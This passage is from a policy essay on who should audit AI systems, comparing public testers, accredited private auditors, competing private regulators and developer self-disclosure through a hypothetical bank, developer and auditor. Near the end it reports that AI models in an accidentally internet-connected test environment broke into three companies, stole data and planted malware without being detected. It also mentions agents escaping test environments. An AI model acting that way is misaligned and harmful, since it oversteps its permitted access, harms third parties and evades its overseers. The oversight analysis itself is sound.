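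If Larch hired Tern, Tern could run January's applications through the new version and show that the scores had fallen. To rule out other causes, it would want to run June's applications through the old version, but only Marlow could provide that version. Tern might also want to check for ethnic bias, but birthplace is only a rough guide to ethnicity. Under the amended Act, companies may process sensitive personal data to detect bias only when "strictly necessary", so Larch may not have the records Tern needs.

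Larch could avoid much of this if its contract with Marlow required notice before each update, continued access to the old version, and answers to its auditor's questions. A rule proposed by New York City would give companies a stronger reason to negotiate such terms by stopping them from escaping liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming the technology they used. A small bank might still lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a frontier developer.

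The postponed deadline creates another gap. If Larch had launched its system in November 2027, the high-risk rules would have applied only after the system's design changed significantly. Larch could argue that it had not redesigned anything in March, because Marlow had replaced the model.

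## Should regulators, licensed private auditors or developers do the auditing?

Finding out why Larch's loan system changed took evidence from several organisations, and auditing a frontier developer involves even more varied tasks. Testing a model's knowledge of pathogens, for example, takes different skills from checking whether a company kept its promises. Governments could run the most dangerous tests themselves, supervise private auditors, or license private firms that compete to regulate developers. They could also leave most checks to developers and require them to disclose the results.

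### Sorting audits by risk

Stein and colleagues drew a three-step method from the nine auditing regimes they compared, most of them American:

1. **Judge how critical the audit is.** This depends mainly on how much harm the technology could do, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the evidence is. A public body, or experts it appoints, should do the most critical work. A company may select its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
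2. **Ask who can do it efficiently.** Some auditors already have the staff, skills and access, and others could build them. If there are many audits to do and none of them needs sensitive information, private firms are a good choice.
3. **Choose an auditor who fits both answers.** The options are a public body, experts it appoints, an auditor the company selects, and the company's own staff.

Private parties do most of the testing of radio devices in the United States, because there are too many kinds for officials to test each one and a faulty device usually does little harm. At nuclear plants, a cyberattack could be catastrophic and the evidence is secret, so public bodies assess that evidence themselves.

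The table applies the method to three jobs at Marlow.

| Question | Security review | White-box test for dangerous biological knowledge | Check that Marlow followed its safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor do? | Checks who can reach the weights and tries to break in | Examines the model's internals and searches for inputs that defeat its safeguards | Compares the plan with test logs and release decisions, and interviews staff |
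| What if the auditor is wrong? | Thieves could copy the model | The model could help someone kill many people | A broken promise could go unnoticed |
| How settled are the methods? | Fairly settled | Unsettled | Settled, if the plan is specific |
| How sensitive is the evidence? | Policies are not very sensitive; details of the defences are | Extremely | Mostly commercial secrets |
| Who has the skills? | Many security firms | Very few people | Many compliance auditors, with some technical help |
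| Who should do it? | A private firm, with public staff for the most sensitive parts | A public body or experts it appoints | A private firm under public oversight |

Stein and colleagues generally assign security audits to private firms, but acknowledge that some involve information that could harm the public. A report on the weakest point in the defences around Marlow's weights would be very useful to a thief, so it makes sense to split the security review.

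One proposal for the biological test is a team of government officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer, Marlow. Marlow's staff would know where to look, but they should not decide whether the model passes.

A private firm could determine whether Marlow ran every test in its safety plan. Deciding whether those tests were good enough requires judging how much danger is acceptable. By the same three steps, a public body should be involved in that decision.

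The method is a sensible way to sort tasks, but it doesn't prove that public auditors do better work. Stein and colleagues studied how governments had divided the work but didn't measure which systems were effective. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, and the FAA still lost track of the 737 MAX's software. Some of their measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to estimate public concern about an industry.

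A stronger argument for public auditing is that regulators learn by doing it. In aviation and the life sciences, public bodies gained experience through access to companies' information, wrote clearer guidelines, and over time let private auditors do more. A government that leaves all the difficult AI tests to private firms from the start may never learn enough to supervise those firms.

### How many people are available?

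Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body would need hundreds of staff. They compared the workforces of other American regulators and scaled them to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. They call the result simplistic, partly because an industry's revenue does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

CAISI, the American testing body, has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, including part of a loan from a government technology fund, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing power. The president has requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs about $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

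Jay Obernolte, a congressman who sponsors legislation to establish CAISI in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In summer 2026, he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reported. At IFP's cost per employee, 300 employees would cost $105 million, so his figure is consistent with Stein and colleagues' estimate.

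Britain has gone further, with more than 100 technical staff at its AI Security Institute. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend about $850 million a year on AI evaluation to match Britain's spending as a share of its government budget.

Governments also have to pay for computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the British institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests could understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An underfunded public body could therefore find little risk in a dangerous model without making any obvious mistake.

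Private evaluators have grown quickly, mostly on charitable money. METR received about $17 million of the $38 million that donors gave through the Audacious Project for joint work with RAND, a research organisation, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR reported $71 million in commitments, almost five times CAISI's annual budget, though donors may pay it over several years. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes and turning contractors into permanent staff.

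Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the law needs to require and reward independent checks, and that talent is not the obstacle because METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, security companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise. They are right that the skills exist, but few people have them. METR's embedded team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six members each, while Stein and colleagues expect a single threat to need up to a dozen auditors.

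Some of this private capacity also serves governments. METR works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. A government that hired more experts would probably take some of them from the evaluators it hoped to supervise. The shortage is therefore a reason to train more people, whoever employs them.

### Political pressure on public testers

A well-staffed public body can still lose its independence. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on White House moves to rein in CAISI. Republican senator Ted Budd then cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In the same letter, he asked the administration to allow publication where possible, because other researchers and companies benefited from the research.

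Budd's letter also describes an executive order of 2 June that directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. There are good reasons to classify some results, but the NSA is a spy agency that can use software flaws against foreign targets, so its interests may differ from those of companies that want the flaws fixed.

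CAISI did not stop publishing completely. NIST, its parent agency, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on 16 June. One assessment of a Chinese model is little evidence of whether CAISI can still publish unfavorable findings about American ones.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether officials are using their powers fairly. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, describes a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over whether one product was too dangerous to sell. According to the article, Anthropic said that rival models could do the same thing and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. If officials had both the test results and the power to stop a model, they could treat a company they disliked more harshly than its rivals, and outsiders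 would struggle to tell.

The opposite danger is that officials become too sympathetic to developers. Both hire from the same small pool of experts. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister. A ban on hiring from AI companies would leave public testers with far less expertise. Even so, the nuclear regulator's delay at Davis-Besse showed that the danger is real.

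Public bodies must also protect the dangerous material they hold. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute described recent changes to the security of its frontier evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. Security clearances reduce the risk of staff leaking secrets, but they do not stop an AI agent from escaping a badly built test environment.

### Private auditors under a public supervisor

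Brundage and colleagues would let private organisations, both commercial and nonprofit, carry out the audits. They reject relying on disclosure alone because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They also reject letting companies check themselves, given how that has gone in other industries, and they do not want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, staff and speed.

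Their solution is for private auditors to examine the secret evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a nonprofit, so that it could change its methods faster than a government agency. Auditors would earn accreditation at different levels and for different specialisms. A biosecurity firm, for example, would not need expertise in computer security, because firms could work together on one audit.

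The proposal also tries to limit capture. Standard contracts would make it harder for Marlow to shop around for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Before passing an audit law, governments could create demand for audits by refusing to buy AI systems from unaudited companies.

Private auditors have a clear advantage over a single public tester because a minister cannot silence them all with one instruction. In November 2026, five months after CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing, METR published its report on the pace of Anthropic's research. But METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to write it, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Private auditors are therefore better protected from the government than from the developer, unless a law gives them rights against it.

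The supervisor could also come under political pressure, as the PCAOB has. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to a company's board and executives but to regulators only "in some cases". A regulator that sees the same redacted report as the public will have trouble judging whether an auditor did its job.

Many of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could win work under this system. Brundage was a senior adviser at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how AVERI balances closeness to the industry with independence from it. Colonel Carter had a similar interest in 1933, when he persuaded senators to give work to his profession. Brundage and colleagues argue their case much more carefully than he did, but legislators should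 still consult people who have nothing to gain from the system.

Brundage and colleagues would let private firms run white-box tests for the worst dangers if the firms had secure access, while Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved. This is their main disagreement. A government could compromise by appointing private specialists, giving them security clearances and having them report to a public official. The European Commission can already appoint outside experts for its evaluations.

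### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private firms a larger role. They think that governments are too slow to write good technical rules for AI, but that industry has no democratic right to decide which risks the public should accept. Under their proposal, governments would set the goals and private regulators would work out how to reach them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for business.

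In one example, about bioweapons, a government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then license companies that could give "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks would not make a model useful for producing biological weapons. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant, review the companies frequently at first, and add more precise measures as they learned.

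If Marlow hired Tern under this system, Tern could not only write a report but also set rules for Marlow's filter, monitor it with Tern's own software and, with the government's authorisation, fine Marlow for violations. Marlow could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but supposedly not to a more lenient one, because every licensed firm would have to meet the government's goal.

Hadfield and Clark expect the market to attract investors and engineers who would build better tools for overseeing AI. They doubt that public employees would have the incentives or support to build them. That is too pessimistic, since the British institute has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a test. But one tool does not show that public bodies could match the investment that a large private market might attract.

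The market could also be international. If Canada and Japan both licensed Tern, one contract could give Marlow access to both countries, and each government could still set its own goals. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but a fault in Tern's methods would affect both countries.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a milder, voluntary version, in which developers that take part can earn a certificate and greater legal certainty. Fathom presents this as separating the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI companies. Hadfield is a senior adviser to Fathom, according to its *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*, and Clark works at Anthropic, which these rules would cover.

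Scholl argues that the firms would compete on speed and cost while doing the least the government's rules allowed. He thinks Fathom's version is weaker than Hadfield and Clark's because its verifiers could not impose meaningful penalties without cutting off their own income.

Hadfield and Clark have several replies to this kind of objection:

- The government can suspend or revoke the licence of a firm that misses its safety goals.
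- Rival firms have a reason to expose a competitor that wins clients by cheating.
- Officials may find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies.
- The government can limit each firm's market share and make it easy for clients to switch.

These replies are convincing when the government can measure results. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crashed twice as often as those overseen by another, officials could see it in the accident figures. Bioweapon attacks are so rare that officials would have to judge the quality of Tern's tests instead, which takes much the same expertise as running them. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need technical experts. Without these experts, officials would not notice when firms began to compete by being lenient.

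Rivals may not notice either, because they can't see Tern's confidential work at Marlow. The advantage of supervising fewer companies also almost disappears at the frontier. If five licensed firms regulated six developers, officials would have only one fewer company to supervise than if they regulated the developers directly.

Hadfield and Clark admit that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. They also warn that underfunded oversight could fail as it did with credit ratings and the 737 MAX, and that after a disaster, legislators might dictate the technical details. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models these markets mathematically, asks whether new private regulators could avoid being bought by AI companies. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire suggests that this is a practical concern, so a licence would need to restrict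 who can own a private regulator.

Regulatory markets therefore look more suitable for common uses of AI, such as hiring or banking, than for frontier models. Many companies use AI for these purposes, and officials can count the results. Scholl's objection applies most strongly to rare catastrophes, where a lenient auditor could keep its clients for years before anyone discovered the mistake.

Scholl also doubts that private verifiers would keep facts out of politics, as Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, hopes they will. He points out that strong evidence that vaccines are safe has not protected them from political attack. A government that disliked Tern's findings could threaten its licence, much as it could cut a public tester's budget.

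### Leaving most checks with developers

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* makes the case for this approach. Rules written too early may lock in bad methods, but waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. If developers have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, governments can collect evidence now and write better rules later.

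Letting developers audit themselves is fast and keeps secrets inside the company. It also gives officials less power to favour one developer over another. But executives at a handful of companies still decide how much risk to take, and the public has to rely on them to look for problems and report what they find.

In 2026, after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. According to Freedman and Hadfield, the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody detected the break-ins when they happened. A duty to report incidents would not have helped at that point, because Anthropic did not know about the break-ins.

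Freedman and Hadfield conclude that the public needs independent institutions that can discover such incidents. An outside auditor might not have found these incidents, particularly if it visited once a year and read only what Anthropic selected. It would have needed to search the logs itself or check beforehand that the test environment was closed. Still, a second team with different assumptions might have caught what the first team missed.

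*Trust but Verify* says that, even with SB 53, California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Disclosure gives regulators and auditors good evidence, but someone still has to check it.

### Which powers can a government delegate?

Private organisations can design and run tests, read records and sign conclusions. These tasks take skill, and one auditor can correct another's mistakes. The power to force a company to act, or to decide how much danger the public must accept, is harder to delegate to them.

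For example, a law can give Tern the right to see Marlow's test logs, as Illinois's law will for auditors there. But if Marlow refuses, Tern cannot search its offices or fine it. Tern can withdraw from the audit or tell readers what it could not see, but only a court or regulator can make Marlow comply. A private right to evidence therefore needs a public authority to enforce it quickly.

Governments can give private auditors part of the power to halt a model by banning the release of models that lack an auditor's certificate. The EU has a similar rule for many medical devices. But the auditor's power comes from the law that makes the certificate compulsory. Once a model is on sale, stopping it may also require orders to cloud companies and customers that have no contract with the auditor.

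Halting a model can cause serious harm too. If hospitals were using Marlow's model when Tern found a fault, someone would have to weigh the risk of a biological attack against the risk to patients who relied on the model. Tern could advise on both risks, but it has no public mandate to choose between them. A regulator should make that decision, explain as much of its reasoning as security allows, and let Marlow challenge it in court. In an emergency, the challenge could come after the shutdown.

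Setting the standard involves both kinds of power. Tern's specialists may know better than any official how to measure whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. But it is a political choice whether the public should accept 40 such answers in a thousand, or none. Hadfield and Clark are right that only governments should set such goals, though their own example leaves much to the experts who would interpret "high confidence".

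A regulator with public authority still needs the developer. Marlow's engineers can shut down the model faster than anyone else, and they may be the first to see that something is wrong. The regulator can require them to prepare for a shutdown and order one if they refuse. But if Marlow has published the model's weights, neither the company nor the regulator can recall every copy, so any decision to stop the release has to come before publication.
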